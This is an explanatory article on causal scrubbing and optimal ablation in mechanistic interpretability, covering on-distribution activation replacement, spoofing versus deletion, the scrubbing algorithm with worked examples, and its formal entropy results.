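# Causal scrubbing and optimal ablation: replacing activations without pushing a network off distribution

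## What it means for a replaced activation to be on distribution

Causal scrubbing and optimal ablation are methods for finding out what the parts of a trained neural network contribute to its output. They belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reconstruct the algorithms inside a network from its internal computations. In both methods, a researcher runs the network on an input, replaces the value that one part has produced, lets the rest of the run continue, and compares the output with that of an unmodified run. If the output gets much worse, the part presumably mattered for the task.

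This inference can fail because the substitute value can leave the network in an internal state that no ordinary input produces. A bad output may then come from that unusual state, and the researcher learns little about the part. *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, takes its substitutes from other inputs that a hypothesis about the network treats as equivalent. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) inserts a single constant, chosen to do the least damage to performance. Judging either method requires knowing what "on distribution" means for an internal value, and researchers use the phrase in two senses.

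### Activations, graphs and replacements

In a computational graph of a network, each node is a computation, and an edge from one node to another means that the first node's output is an input to the second. A node's activation is the value it produces on a given input. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, treats this graph as a causal graph, in which every component between input and output may transmit part of the input's effect. Researchers choose how finely to draw the graph, so a node can be a single multiplication or a whole layer.

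GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, completes the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI). The model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector for each one. Twelve layers update these vectors in turn. Each layer contains twelve attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and one multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately. Every head and MLP adds its output to the running vectors. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for each possible next token. The graph has one node per head and one per MLP, so there are 156 components to test.

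$M(x)$ is the network's output on input $x$, $A(x)$ is the activation of component $A$, and $M_A(x, a)$ is the output when $a$ replaces that activation. To compute $M_A(x, a)$, we evaluate every node before $A$ as usual, replace $A(x)$ with $a$, and evaluate the later nodes from their new inputs. A later head therefore works on the altered running vector.

Ablation makes such a replacement to see how the output changes without the component's own value. Zero ablation sets the head's activation to zero, which gives the output $M_A(x, 0)$. Mean ablation inserts the head's average activation over IOI prompts $X'$, which gives $M_A(x, \mathbb{E}[A(X')])$. Resample ablation inserts the head's activation on a single IOI prompt $X'$, chosen at random and independently of $x$, which gives $M_A(x, A(X'))$.

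The right replacement depends on the claim being tested. Redwood Research point out that if the claim were that the network makes no use at all of a module's activations, one could insert enormous numbers, which would wreck almost any network. They prefer a weaker claim, that the behaviour may depend on general properties of the activations, such as their usual size and spread, but not on anything that varies with the input. Resampling preserves those general properties and cuts the link to the input. Replacing activations with zero has no comparable justification. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero arbitrary because nothing in training makes it neutral.

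### Two standards of realism

Resampling is well regarded because of arguments like these. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) adopts it as the most realistic of the three options. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), a study of transformers that fit formulas to data, uses the label "distribution-aware" both for replacing an activation with its mean and for replacements built from altered inputs.

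Considered alone, a value inserted by resampling is marginally realistic, meaning that the component produces it on some ordinary input. A mean may not be. If a head's activations fall into two clusters, for example, their average lies in the gap between them. A set of activations is jointly realistic when all of them occur together on some ordinary input, which is a much stronger property. Both definitions depend on whether "ordinary" inputs are IOI prompts or English text at large. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists this reference distribution among the choices that researchers often leave implicit.

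Suppose two heads in the example both carry the name of the person who gives the apple, so they agree on every ordinary prompt. If a researcher resamples one of them from a prompt about Tom, that head will carry "Tom" while the other still carries "Mary". This combination never occurs on an ordinary prompt, even though each value does on its own.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that swapping coordinates between activation vectors that ordinary inputs produce always gives another vector in that set only if the set is a full product. This means that every natural value of each coordinate occurs with every combination of natural values of the others. To see why, suppose swaps never lead outside the set. Any combination of natural values can be built one coordinate at a time, taking each value from a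 natural vector that has it, so every combination must already belong to the set. A disc of radius $r$ centred at the origin fails the condition. The points $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ both lie on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of the first point with the second coordinate of the second gives $(r, r)$, which is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre and therefore outside the disc.

Two perfectly correlated components fail it as badly as possible, because their natural values form a line. Grant and colleagues attach a decision to such a pair. Let four components feed the score

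$$y = h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_4,$$

let the network's answer depend on the sign of $y$, and let $h_1 = h_2$ on every ordinary input. The first two terms then always cancel, and the answer depends only on $h_3$ and $h_4$. One input produces $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ and a score of 1; another produces $(3, 3, -1, -1)$ and a score of −1. Now copy only $h_2$ from the second input into a run on the first. The state becomes $(1, 3, 1, 1)$ and the score becomes −1. The inserted 3 is a perfectly natural value for $h_2$, yet the answer flips, and the new score even matches that of the input from which the 3 came. A researcher who suspected that $h_2$ carries the answer would take this as confirmation. Grant and colleagues consider exact cancellation of this kind unlikely in practical models, so the example establishes that the error can happen and gives no idea how often it does.

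In statistics, researchers who measure the importance of a model's input variables can keep a replacement jointly realistic by drawing it from its conditional distribution given all the other variables. This method fails inside a network because, as Li and Janson observe, the components nearly determine one another, and the other neurons in a layer usually suffice to recover any one neuron's value. Conditioning on them would mostly return the original value, so the ablation would remove nothing. Almost any intervention that does remove something produces a combination of activations with practically zero probability. Strict joint realism is therefore too much to require of an ablation, and it is more useful to ask which departures from it distort the result.

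### Why unnatural states mislead

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce loss on the states that training inputs produce, but it doesn't directly constrain what later layers compute from other states. An ablation that produces one of these other states can therefore make a component look more or less important than it is. In the cancelling pair, it makes an unimportant component look vital. It can also hide a component's importance if the unnatural state activates a normally inactive part of the network whose output happens to compensate for what the ablation removed.

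Grant and colleagues call such normally inactive parts hidden pathways, and they construct one in a network with three hidden units, each of which outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. The network assigns an input to class A when the three outputs sum to more than zero. The third unit outputs zero on every natural input of either class. They then add the average difference between the two classes' activations to those of class B inputs, a common way to change a network's answer. In one of their two cases, the sum rises from 0 to 0.5 and the answer switches to A as intended, but the entire 0.5 comes from the third unit, so the network reaches the expected answer through a mechanism it never uses on natural inputs.

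Other departures from the distribution are harmless. If the next layer multiplies its input $h$ by a weight matrix $W$, and the replacement shifts $h$ by a vector $v$ with $Wv = 0$, then $W(h + v) = Wh$ and everything downstream stays the same.

Telling harmful from harmless departures in a real model is hard because nobody knows in advance which mechanism is the natural one. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) addressed this problem by planting hidden pathways in four pretrained language models of 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways are inactive on all the benchmark prompts, and switching them off shows which interventions succeeded only because of them. The interventions were mostly copied or optimised activations meant to change an answer, not ablations, but the issue is the same. Distance from natural activations at the point of intervention was a poor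 guide to which successes were genuine. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two distance measures separated wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones with scores of 0.21 to 0.46, where 0.5 is chance. The misleading interventions tended to lie closer to natural activations than the sound ones.

One family of planted pathways tests the gap between marginal and joint realism almost directly, by spreading its effect over 128 neurons and clipping each to its own natural range so that only the combination is unnatural. Liu and Chen also built a check that reruns the network with every later neuron held within its natural range and measures how much of the decision disappears. The check caught 80 to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes when individual neurons had left their range, but at most 2.6% when only the combination was unnatural. In models without planted pathways, no more than 0.8% of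 successful standard interventions depended heavily on out-of-range neurons, which offers some reassurance. But the check would have missed unnatural combinations there too, so how common they are remains unknown.

### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson classify the damage from a replacement by its cause rather than by distance from natural states. A replacement can hurt performance through deletion, which removes information about the input that later computation needed, or through spoofing, which inserts false information. Spoofing may cause the network to process $x$ as if it were a different input $x'$. The false information may instead contradict what the remaining components still carry about $x$, making later activations incoherent because training never covered such a mixture. For example, suppose that resampling a head inserts the name "Tom". If that head was the model's only source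 for the name, the model treats the prompt as one about Tom. If other heads still carry "Mary", later computation receives conflicting names.

An importance score should reflect only the deletion of a component's information, but spoofing can make the score infinite. Suppose a classifier has two possible inputs, $x$ and $x'$. It outputs the probabilities $(1, 0)$ on $x$ and $(0, 1)$ on $x'$, and it relies entirely on component $A$ to tell them apart. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the intact output $p$ to the ablated output $q$, which is $\sum_i p_i \log(p_i / q_i)$. Without $A$'s information, the sensible output is $(0.5, 0.5)$, and the loss on $x$ is $1 \cdot \log(1/0.5) = \log 2$, or about 0.69. (Li and Janson print $\log 0.5$, which has the wrong sign, since this divergence is never negative.) If the researcher instead inserts $A(x')$ during a run on $x$, the classifier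 outputs $(0, 1)$. The loss is then infinite because the correct label has probability zero.

The infinite loss comes from the classifier's total certainty, but a gap remains when the classifier is less certain. For a classifier that outputs $(0.99, 0.01)$ on one input and $(0.01, 0.99)$ on the other, an even split gives a loss of about 0.64, and the wrong input's activation gives about 4.5. If the two inputs are equally common, resample ablation draws the wrong one half the time, so its average loss is about 2.25, roughly 3.5 times the loss from the missing information alone.

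The spoofed run can be entirely on distribution. The classifier depends on $A$ alone, so every activation from $A$ onwards is exactly what an ordinary run on $x'$ would produce. The measurement still overstates how much losing $A$ hurts performance. Conversely, a replacement that never occurs naturally doesn't spoof the model if later computation treats it just like the original. So a natural-looking state is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for measuring the effect of deletion accurately.

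### Total and partial ablation

How much information a replacement removes depends on whether it still varies with the current input. Li and Janson define a total ablation as one whose replacement is statistically independent of $x$. Zero, mean and resample ablation are all total, as is replacing the activation with their optimal constant. Each removes all the information the component's activation carried about the input, so any difference between their measured losses comes from spoofing. In a partial ablation, the replacement may depend on $x$. Adding random noise to $A(x)$ is a simple example, since the noisy value still contains some information about the original.

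The most widely used partial method is counterfactual ablation. It pairs each input $x$ with an altered input $\pi(x)$ that differs only in the detail relevant to the task, and inserts the component's activation on the altered input, which gives $M_A(x, A(\pi(x)))$. For IOI, $\pi(x)$ is the same sentence with other names. Because nearly all the words match, the inserted activation is consistent with the other components' activations except on the names, so there are fewer contradictions than with a randomly drawn prompt. However, somebody has to design the pairs for each task, which may be impossible for broad behaviours. $A(\pi(x))$ also retains any information that $x$ and $\pi(x)$ share. If the network uses that information, counterfactual ablation removes too little and underestimates the component's importance.

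Papers use "resample" for different methods, so results under that name are not directly comparable. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses "resample ablation" for the paired, counterfactual method, and *Explaining the Explainer* uses "resample patching" for inserting an average over altered inputs. Neither is the random, independent draw that Li and Janson classify as total.

Causal scrubbing makes both full and partial replacements. If a component is unimportant under the hypothesis, its replacement activation comes from an input chosen independently of the current one. If the hypothesis assigns the component a meaning, the replacement comes from an input that shares that meaning with the current one, so the replacement is partial by design.

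## How causal scrubbing resamples from equivalent inputs

Suppose a researcher thinks that one attention head in GPT-2 small carries the name of the person who gives the apple, and that nothing else in the head's activation matters for the IOI task. The researcher can test this by drawing replacement activations only from prompts in which Mary is the giver, since those activations should be interchangeable if the hypothesis is right. Plain resample ablation can't test it, because a randomly drawn prompt usually has a different giver, so the output would get worse even if the hypothesis were right.

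Redwood Research developed causal scrubbing, which treats a hypothesis about a network as a definition of which activations one can swap without affecting the network's behaviour. The algorithm makes these swaps throughout the network in a single run, and the researcher then compares the resulting loss with the original.

### From a claim to a replacement

Let $L(x, a)$ be the loss on input $x$ when $a$ replaces the activation of component $A$. If $A$'s activations matter only as a distribution, and carry no relevant information about the particular input, then

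$$\mathbb{E}[L(x, A(x))] = \mathbb{E}[L(x, A(x'))],$$

where $x'$ is an independent draw from the same dataset. Only the pairing of activations with inputs differs between the two sides.

Now suppose the hypothesis is that $A$ represents a feature, such as the giver's name, whose value on $x$ is $u(x)$. It then claims that $A$ carries no relevant information beyond $u(x)$. The equation stays the same, but we draw $x'$ only from inputs with $u(x') = u(x)$. This leaves $u$ intact and scrambles whatever else the activation contains. Redwood Research argue that zero and mean ablation test such claims poorly, because fixing an activation changes the network slightly, while the claim is about the unmodified network.

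*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) reports both kinds of draw for a set of channels, which are groups of activations in an image-processing layer. These channels seemed to track the location of a piece of cheese in a maze. Replacing their activations with those from another maze barely changed the network's behaviour when the cheese was in the same place, but changed it significantly when the cheese was elsewhere. The significant change shows that the channels matter, but the same-location test was needed to show that little in them affects behaviour apart from the location of the cheese.

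### The three parts of a hypothesis

To use causal scrubbing, a researcher chooses a dataset $D$ and a function $f$ whose average over $D$ needs explaining. Usually $f$ is the loss of a network $M$, so each input pairs data $z$ with its correct label $y$, and $f(z, y) = \text{loss}(M(z), y)$. The method also works for other quantities, such as the probability that a language model gives to a particular word.

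A hypothesis is a triple $h = (G, I, c)$:

- $G$ is a computational graph of the network. It has to give the same value as $f$ on every possible input.
- $I$ is the interpretation, a human-readable graph whose nodes compute features such as "the first number exceeds 3".
- $c$ is the correspondence, which maps each node of $I$ to a different node of $G$. It maps input to input and output to output, and it preserves edges: if $I$ has an edge from $v$ to $u$, then $G$ has an edge from $c(v)$ to $c(u)$.

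The correspondence records which node goes with which feature, but not how the activation encodes the feature. A head could represent "true" by any vector. Under the hypothesis, any node of $G$ that no node of $I$ maps to is unimportant for $f$.

Importance can also vary from edge to edge. An attention head computes queries and keys, which determine how much it reads from each earlier token, and values, which determine what it copies from them. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, a PDF version of the Redwood work by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, gives an early hypothesis about a two-layer language model in which $I$ matches $G$ except for one missing edge, from the first layer to the values of certain second-layer heads. Under this hypothesis, the first layer's output is important to those heads' queries and keys but not to their values. The hypothesis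 specifies only which paths matter, not what any activation means.

Each node $u$ of $I$ divides the inputs into equivalence classes, where $x$ and $x'$ belong to the same class when $u(x) = u(x')$. The feature "the first number exceeds 3" creates two classes, and the feature "the giver's name" creates one class per name. Causal scrubbing uses only these classes from the interpretation, so it tests a weaker claim than the informal one that an activation represents a feature. Redwood Research acknowledges that the method can't eliminate every incorrect hypothesis.

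*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) discusses an example from Scheurer and colleagues in which causal scrubbing can't distinguish a correct interpretation from an incorrect one. In a small computation with positive inputs, one node holds $1/x_0$. One interpretation labels this node correctly, and the other labels it $x_0$. Inputs that agree on $x_0$ also agree on $1/x_0$, so both labels group the inputs into the same classes. Swapping activations between inputs in the same class never changes the node's activation, so both interpretations receive a perfect score.

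### The algorithm

The algorithm starts at the output and works back towards the input. At each node, it uses a reference input to determine the feature values that the node's activation should represent.

1. Draw a reference input $x$ at random from $D$, and begin at the output node.
2. For each important parent of the current node, draw a new input that agrees with the current reference on that parent's interpreted value. Make the new input the reference for that parent, and repeat steps 2 to 4 there.
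3. Draw one further input at random, with no restriction. Run the network on it normally, and take the activations of all the current node's unimportant parents from that run.
4. Compute the current node from the activations that its parents now have.

In pseudocode, with $u$ a node of the interpretation and $x$ its current reference input:

```
scrub(u, x):
    n = c(u)
    if n is an input node: return x
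    r = random input from D
    for each parent p of n in G:
        if p = c(v) for some parent v of u in I:
            x_new = random input from D with v(x_new) = v(x)
            value[p] = scrub(v, x_new)
        else:
            value[p] = activation of p on r
    return n computed from value

scrubbed loss = average of scrub(output node of I, x)
                over random x from D
```

The new input has to agree on the parent's feature, because agreement on the current node's feature isn't enough. Suppose a node computes "P or Q" and is true on two inputs, but P is false on the first and Q is false on the second. Taking P from the first and Q from the second would make the node false, and a correct hypothesis would fail. The pseudocode in Chan and colleagues' PDF contains this error, although their prose describes the correct rule.

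All the unimportant parents of one node share a single random input $r$ so that the result doesn't depend on how finely the researcher divides the graph. If each parent had its own random input, an unimportant attention layer treated as one node would receive one input, and the same layer treated as twelve heads would receive twelve. A researcher can also reasonably sample inputs separately to test a more specific hypothesis, because separate samples permit combinations of activations that a shared sample rules out.

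Every swap leaves the values in the interpretation unchanged, so the test checks only predictions that the output will stay the same. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, lists interchange interventions as the other popular way to validate causal claims about circuits. An interchange intervention can replace an activation with one that has a different meaning, and the researcher then checks whether the output changes as the interpretation predicts. In the maze experiment, for instance, a researcher could move the cheese-tracking activations to a new location as an interchange intervention, but not as a causal scrubbing swap under the hypothesis that those channels track the cheese.

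### An example traced by hand

Redwood Research illustrate the algorithm with a small network whose inputs are three numbers and a true-or-false label. Components $A$, $B$ and $C$ all read the three numbers, and component $D$ combines their outputs into an answer. (Here $D$ is this component, not the dataset.) Under the hypothesis, $A$ tests whether the first number exceeds 3, $B$ tests whether the second does, $D$ is true if at least one test passes, and $C$ and the third number are unimportant. The last node compares $D$ with the label to compute the loss.

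Consider the inputs $(5, 6, 7)$ and $(8, 0, 4)$, both with the label "true". The interpretation gives them these values:

| Input | A: first number > 3 | B: second number > 3 | D: A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 6, 7) | true | true | true |
| (8, 0, 4) | true | false | true |

During a run on $(5, 6, 7)$, the algorithm may therefore take $A$'s activation from $(8, 0, 4)$, because the two inputs agree on $A$'s feature. It cannot replace $B$'s activation on its own in this way, because the inputs disagree on $B$'s feature. But it may replace $D$'s activation with its value on $(8, 0, 4)$, even though $B$'s feature is false there, because $D$ needs only one true value.

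A full run makes many such swaps together. In this example, the reference is $(5, 6, 7)$. The label stays "true" because it is an important parent of the last node, so any new draw has to match it. For $D$, the algorithm needs an input on which "A or B" is true, and here it draws $(8, 0, 4)$. This input becomes the reference for $D$, so $A$ must now be true and $B$ must be false.

For $A$, the algorithm might draw $(9, 1, 2)$, whose first number exceeds 3. For $B$, it might draw $(2, 3, 8)$, whose second number doesn't exceed 3. For the unimportant $C$, it can draw any input, such as $(1, 4, 9)$.

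The algorithm then applies the same rule to the numbers that $A$ and $B$ read. Only the first number matters to $A$, so $A$ keeps the 9 and receives its other two numbers from a random input such as $(4, 2, 0)$. It ends up reading $(9, 2, 0)$. Component $B$ keeps the 3 and takes the rest from another random input, say $(0, 8, 1)$. The complete run looks like this:

| Component | Reference input | Part that must match | Random input for the rest | Numbers it reads |
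|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (9, 1, 2) | first number, 9 | (4, 2, 0) | (9, 2, 0) |
| B | (2, 3, 8) | second number, 3 | (0, 8, 1) | (0, 3, 1) |
| C | none | nothing | (1, 4, 9) | (1, 4, 9) |

Finally, $D$ computes its answer from these three activations, and the last node compares the answer with the label "true". Nothing that reaches $D$ was computed from the original input $(5, 6, 7)$. If the hypothesis is correct, $A$ is still true, $B$ is false, $D$ is true, and the loss stays low.

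An incorrect hypothesis can fail on the same draws. Suppose $A$ actually tests whether the second number exceeds 3. On an unmodified run with $(5, 6, 7)$, $A$ is true and the network gives the right answer. In the scrubbed run, $A$ is computed from $(9, 2, 0)$, so it is false. Since $B$ is also false, $D$ gives the wrong answer and the loss rises.

The interpretation may be an imperfect rule for predicting the label. If the label of $(5, 6, 7)$ were "false", the hypothesis would imply that the network gets this input wrong, and a faithful scrubbed run should get it wrong too. Causal scrubbing aims to reproduce the network's loss, including the loss from its mistakes.

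A researcher could also test a coarser hypothesis that treats "the first or second number exceeds 3" as a single step, with no separate nodes for $A$ and $B$. The algorithm would then swap $D$'s computation only as a whole. Both hypotheses predict the same answers, but the one with separate nodes allows more swaps, which gives the network more chances to fail.

### The treeified network and its cost

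In an ordinary run, each component has one activation, and all the components that depend on it receive that activation. Causal scrubbing must be able to send them different ones. In the two-layer language model above, the first layer has to send one activation to the keys of a later head and may send an unrelated one to its values.

The treeified network makes this possible by giving every path from input to output its own copy of the input. A component that feeds two others appears twice, along with everything upstream of it. In the OR example, each of the three numbers reaches $D$ separately through $A$, $B$ and $C$, which makes nine paths, and the label adds a tenth. With $n$ paths, the treeified network is a function of $n$ inputs, and it equals $f$ when all $n$ are the same.

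In the treeified network, replacing an activation with its value on $x'$ is the same as changing every copy of the input upstream of it to $x'$, so a scrubbed run is an ordinary forward pass on a mixture of inputs. Chan and colleagues describe the algorithm as sampling these mixtures from the most random distribution that preserves certain correlations in the interpretation.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) classifies the method as resample ablation on branches of the treeified network, both inside and outside the proposed circuit. Many circuit tests replace only activations outside the circuit. Causal scrubbing also tests the explanation of what happens inside, for example by giving a node that supposedly detects even numbers the activation it had on a different even number.

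The recursion visits one path at a time, so the program doesn't have to build the tree, but it still has to run the computation for every path. An interpretation with $k$ layers of two nodes, in which each node feeds both nodes of the next layer, has $2k$ nodes and $2^k$ paths. Going from 10 layers to 20 raises the number of nodes from 20 to 40 and the number of paths from 1,024 to more than a million. In the worst case, the running time is therefore exponential in the size of the interpretation. Unimportant parts of the network take much less computation, because the recursion stops there and a normal run on one random input supplies their activations.

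*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which introduces the circuit-finding algorithm ACDC, calls causal scrubbing impractical for somewhat complicated hypotheses for this reason. Smaller cases remain manageable. Redwood Research tested a transformer that classifies whether sequences of parentheses are balanced, and its most detailed hypothesis combined up to 51 inputs in one run. Two attention heads received 4 inputs each, a third received 42 (one per sequence position), and the last input went to a single node that groups all the other terms feeding the final classification.

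Testing each claim separately would take less work, but it wouldn't produce one score for the whole explanation. Buck Shlegeris, one of the Redwood authors, later guessed that no simpler procedure could have replaced the recursion, because he saw no way to get a single score without making every intervention at once.

### Continuous features and the residual

Requiring inputs to agree exactly causes trouble when a feature is continuous. If a component encodes a quantity such as 0.4137, perhaps no other input in the dataset has exactly that value. The algorithm then draws the original input again, which tests nothing. An input with the value 0.4138 would be a sensible substitute, but the exact-match requirement excludes it. Very specific discrete features have the same problem. Redwood Research give the example of a text with a particular first name at three exact positions and a particular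 surname at three others, which probably occurs only once in a large collection of web pages.

The usual remedy is to rewrite $G$. Suppose a researcher has an estimate $\varphi(x)$ of the activation $a(x)$, based on the feature it supposedly encodes. The activation is the sum of the estimate and a residual:

$$a(x) = \varphi(x) + \bigl[a(x) - \varphi(x)\bigr].$$

The two terms become separate nodes of $G$. The hypothesis calls the estimate important and the residual unimportant, so the algorithm keeps $\varphi(x)$ and takes the residual from a random input $r$. It inserts

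$$\varphi(x) + \bigl[a(r) - \varphi(r)\bigr].$$

For example, suppose the estimate is four times the feature. On input $x$, the feature is 0.5 and the activation is 2.03, so the estimate is 2.00 and the residual is 0.03. On input $r$, the feature is 0.8 and the activation is 3.15, so the estimate is 3.20 and the residual is −0.05. The algorithm inserts 2.00 − 0.05 = 1.95, which is close to the original 2.03, whereas plain resampling would insert 3.15.

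The quality of the estimate determines how severe the test is. With a perfect estimate, the residual is always zero and nothing changes. With $\varphi = 0$ everywhere, the residual is the whole activation, and the test becomes plain resample ablation. Between these extremes, the loss rises to the extent that the network uses information that the estimate missed. Redwood Research used this rewrite on a head in the parenthesis classifier that measures what proportion of the parentheses are open. Their function $\varphi$ turned that proportion into a predicted activation, and they resampled the rest. (The PDF calls the residual the important term, which is evidently a slip, since a footnote describes resampling it.)

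They also experimented with a generalised version of causal scrubbing in which the hypothesis specifies a probability for each swap. Inputs could then replace one another more often when their features were more similar. This version had unresolved conceptual problems, such as how to combine two hypotheses into one.

The rules for rewriting $G$ require only that it compute the same function as the network, so a valid graph may not resemble the network's actual computation. If a network has zero loss on every input, for instance, the constant zero is a valid $G$, and any interpretation of it would pass without revealing anything about the network. A high score is therefore evidence about a network's internals only if $G$ still describes them. Chan and colleagues call the freedom to rewrite $G$ one of the biggest theoretical problems with their approach.

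### Loss recovered

To score a hypothesis, Chan and colleagues compare the expected loss of the scrubbed network with two reference points. One is the loss of the intact network, $E_{\text{model}}$. The other is the loss after randomly shuffling which label goes with which output, $E_{\text{randomized}}$. The score is

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{E_{\text{scrubbed}} - E_{\text{randomized}}}{E_{\text{model}} - E_{\text{randomized}}} \times 100\%.$$

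If the intact loss is 0.2, the shuffled loss is 2.2 and the scrubbed loss is 0.7, the hypothesis recovers $(0.7 - 2.2)/(0.2 - 2.2) = 75\%$. The score is above 100% if the scrubbed loss is lower than the intact loss, and below zero if it is higher than the shuffled loss.

The shuffled baseline corresponds to the trivial hypothesis that the network's outputs are unrelated to its inputs, so the algorithm may pair any output with any label. Chan and colleagues prefer this baseline to the loss that a sensible guess would get because they want to explain why the network makes its particular guesses, including their confidence.

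This choice makes the percentages look high. Suppose a classifier gives the correct one of two equally common labels a probability of 0.99. Its loss is $-\log 0.99$, or about 0.01. After shuffling, half of its confident answers are wrong, and the average loss rises to about 2.31. A scrubbed network that has lost all relevant information and gives each label a probability of 0.5 has a loss of $\log 2$, or about 0.69. It still recovers $(0.69 - 2.31)/(0.01 - 2.31)$, or about 70%. Chan and colleagues caution that the score isn't very meaningful as a fraction and is mainly useful for comparing hypotheses.

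### Plain resample ablation as a special case

Causal scrubbing reduces to plain resample ablation when the hypothesis's only simplification is to treat one component as unimportant. In this case, $G$ can be drawn with three nodes: the input, the component $A$, and a final node that contains the rest of the network and the loss. The final node depends on both the input and $A$'s activation. The interpretation has only an input and an output, with an edge between them.

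The algorithm draws a reference input $x$. The input node is an important parent of the final node, and its interpreted value is the input itself, so the only input that agrees with $x$ is $x$. Component $A$ is an unimportant parent, so it takes its activation from a random input $r$. The final node therefore computes the loss of $M_A(x, A(r))$, which is resample ablation as Li and Janson define it.

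Causal scrubbing matches plain resample ablation here because the rest of the network forms a single node. If $A$ feeds two later heads and $G$ shows them separately, causal scrubbing samples separately for each head's unimportant parents, so one head might receive $A$'s activation from a prompt about Tom and the other from a prompt about Alice. To get plain resample ablation from this finer graph, the researcher has to specify that all unimportant activations come from the same input.

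ACDC uses hypotheses of this simple kind. It removes edges from a network's graph one at a time and keeps each removal that doesn't make the result much worse. In the hypotheses it tests, an important node has a different interpreted value for every input, so the algorithm can never replace the node's activation with one from another input. The unimportant nodes all take their activations from the same second input, so each run mixes only two inputs. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* explains that this makes every hypothesis quick to test and avoids the exponential computation. The test covers which paths matter but not what information they carry.

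A hypothesis at the far end of this range treats every node and edge as important and gives each node a different value for every input. It allows no swaps, so it recovers 100% of the loss but explains nothing. A score is informative only if we also know which swaps the hypothesis allowed. A hypothesis that scores 80% when most of a network's activations are replaced may explain more than one that scores 95% when only a few are.

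## What causal scrubbing keeps realistic and what it does not

Plain resample ablation can leave two heads with conflicting information about who gives the apple. Causal scrubbing avoids this if the hypothesis assigns the giver's name to both heads, but their information may still conflict on everything else. One activation might come from a prompt about an apple in a store and the other from a prompt about a book in a park. The algorithm doesn't match objects or places across the heads because the hypothesis doesn't include them.

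Chan and colleagues prove two results about which relationships survive the resampling. The results concern the feature values in the interpretation and the inputs that the algorithm draws, but they don't restrict the activations that the network computes from those inputs. These activations can take values that no ordinary input produces.

### Two formal results

The proofs require the hypothesis to cover the whole network. Chan and colleagues merge the unimportant parents of each important node into one node and give that node the same interpreted value on every input, so any input is an acceptable replacement there. They then treeify both graphs.

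By Lemma 1, every node of the treeified interpretation receives the same joint distribution of inputs in scrubbed runs as on ordinary data. For example, suppose a node computes "P or Q", and P is true while Q is false on 20% of the dataset. The node then receives this combination in 20% of scrubbed runs too, even though the values of P and Q come from different dataset examples.

The proof follows the reference inputs from the output backwards. The first reference is a random draw from the dataset, so it has the dataset's distribution, $D$. Suppose the reference $x$ at some later step also has distribution $D$, and the algorithm draws a new reference $x'$ for a parent $v$. All the inputs with the same value of $v$ form a class $K$. The old reference falls in $K$ with probability $D(K)$, and the algorithm then picks a particular member $x'$ with probability $D(x')/D(K)$. The new reference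 is therefore $x'$ with probability

$$D(K)\cdot\frac{D(x')}{D(K)} = D(x'),$$

so it has distribution $D$ as well. By induction, every reference does. Each parent's new reference also agrees with $x$ on that parent's feature, so the node receives exactly the feature values that its parents have on the single input $x$. Since $x$ has distribution $D$, those values occur together as often as they do on ordinary data.

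Lemma 1 doesn't specify how the inputs on different branches of the tree relate to one another. According to Theorem 2, causal scrubbing produces the distribution over the $n$ copies of the input that has the greatest entropy (a measure of unpredictability) among all those that satisfy Lemma 1. This means it removes every correlation between branches that the lemma doesn't require.

The proof also starts at the output. At each step, it takes one value $y$ and replaces it with the inputs $\mathbf{w}$ from which its node computes it. If $\mathbf{z}$ stands for all the other values currently under consideration, then

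$$H(\mathbf{w}, \mathbf{z}) = H(\mathbf{w}) + H(y, \mathbf{z}) - H(y) - I(\mathbf{w}; \mathbf{z} \mid y),$$

where $H$ is entropy and $I(\mathbf{w}; \mathbf{z} \mid y)$ is the information that $\mathbf{w}$ and $\mathbf{z}$ share beyond what $y$ already reveals. Lemma 1 fixes $H(\mathbf{w})$ and $H(y)$, and the previous step has already made $H(y, \mathbf{z})$ as large as possible. The last term can't be negative, so the total is greatest when that term is zero. Causal scrubbing makes it zero, because once $y$ is known, the draw that supplies $\mathbf{w}$ ignores the other branches. If the number of possible inputs is finite, only one distribution reaches this maximum.

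A small network illustrates both results. It has four equally common inputs, each with a feature $s$ that is 0 or 1. Components $A$ and $B$ read the input, component $C$ adds their activations, and the network outputs "yes" when $C$ is greater than 7.

| Input | Feature s | A | B | C = A + B | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | no |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 10 | yes |
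| 4 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 10 | yes |

Under the hypothesis, $A$, $B$ and $C$ all represent $s$. The treeified network has two copies of the input, one for $A$ and one for $B$. In an ordinary run the copies are identical, so there are four possible pairs, with an entropy of 2 bits. If we drew the copies independently, there would be 16 possible pairs, with an entropy of 4 bits. Causal scrubbing requires only that the copies agree on $s$, which leaves eight equally likely pairs, with an entropy of 3 bits.

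Chan and colleagues also show that this total equals the entropy of the interpretation's output plus the information each node loses in computing its output from its inputs. Here, the output contributes 1 bit, and $A$ and $B$ each lose 1 bit by reducing four inputs to two feature values.

### Activations computed from several inputs

Causal scrubbing copies each unimportant activation from a normal run on one input, so the activation is realistic on its own. All the unimportant activations that feed a given node come from the same run, so they are also realistic together. They may not fit the important activations that feed the same node, since those come from other inputs.

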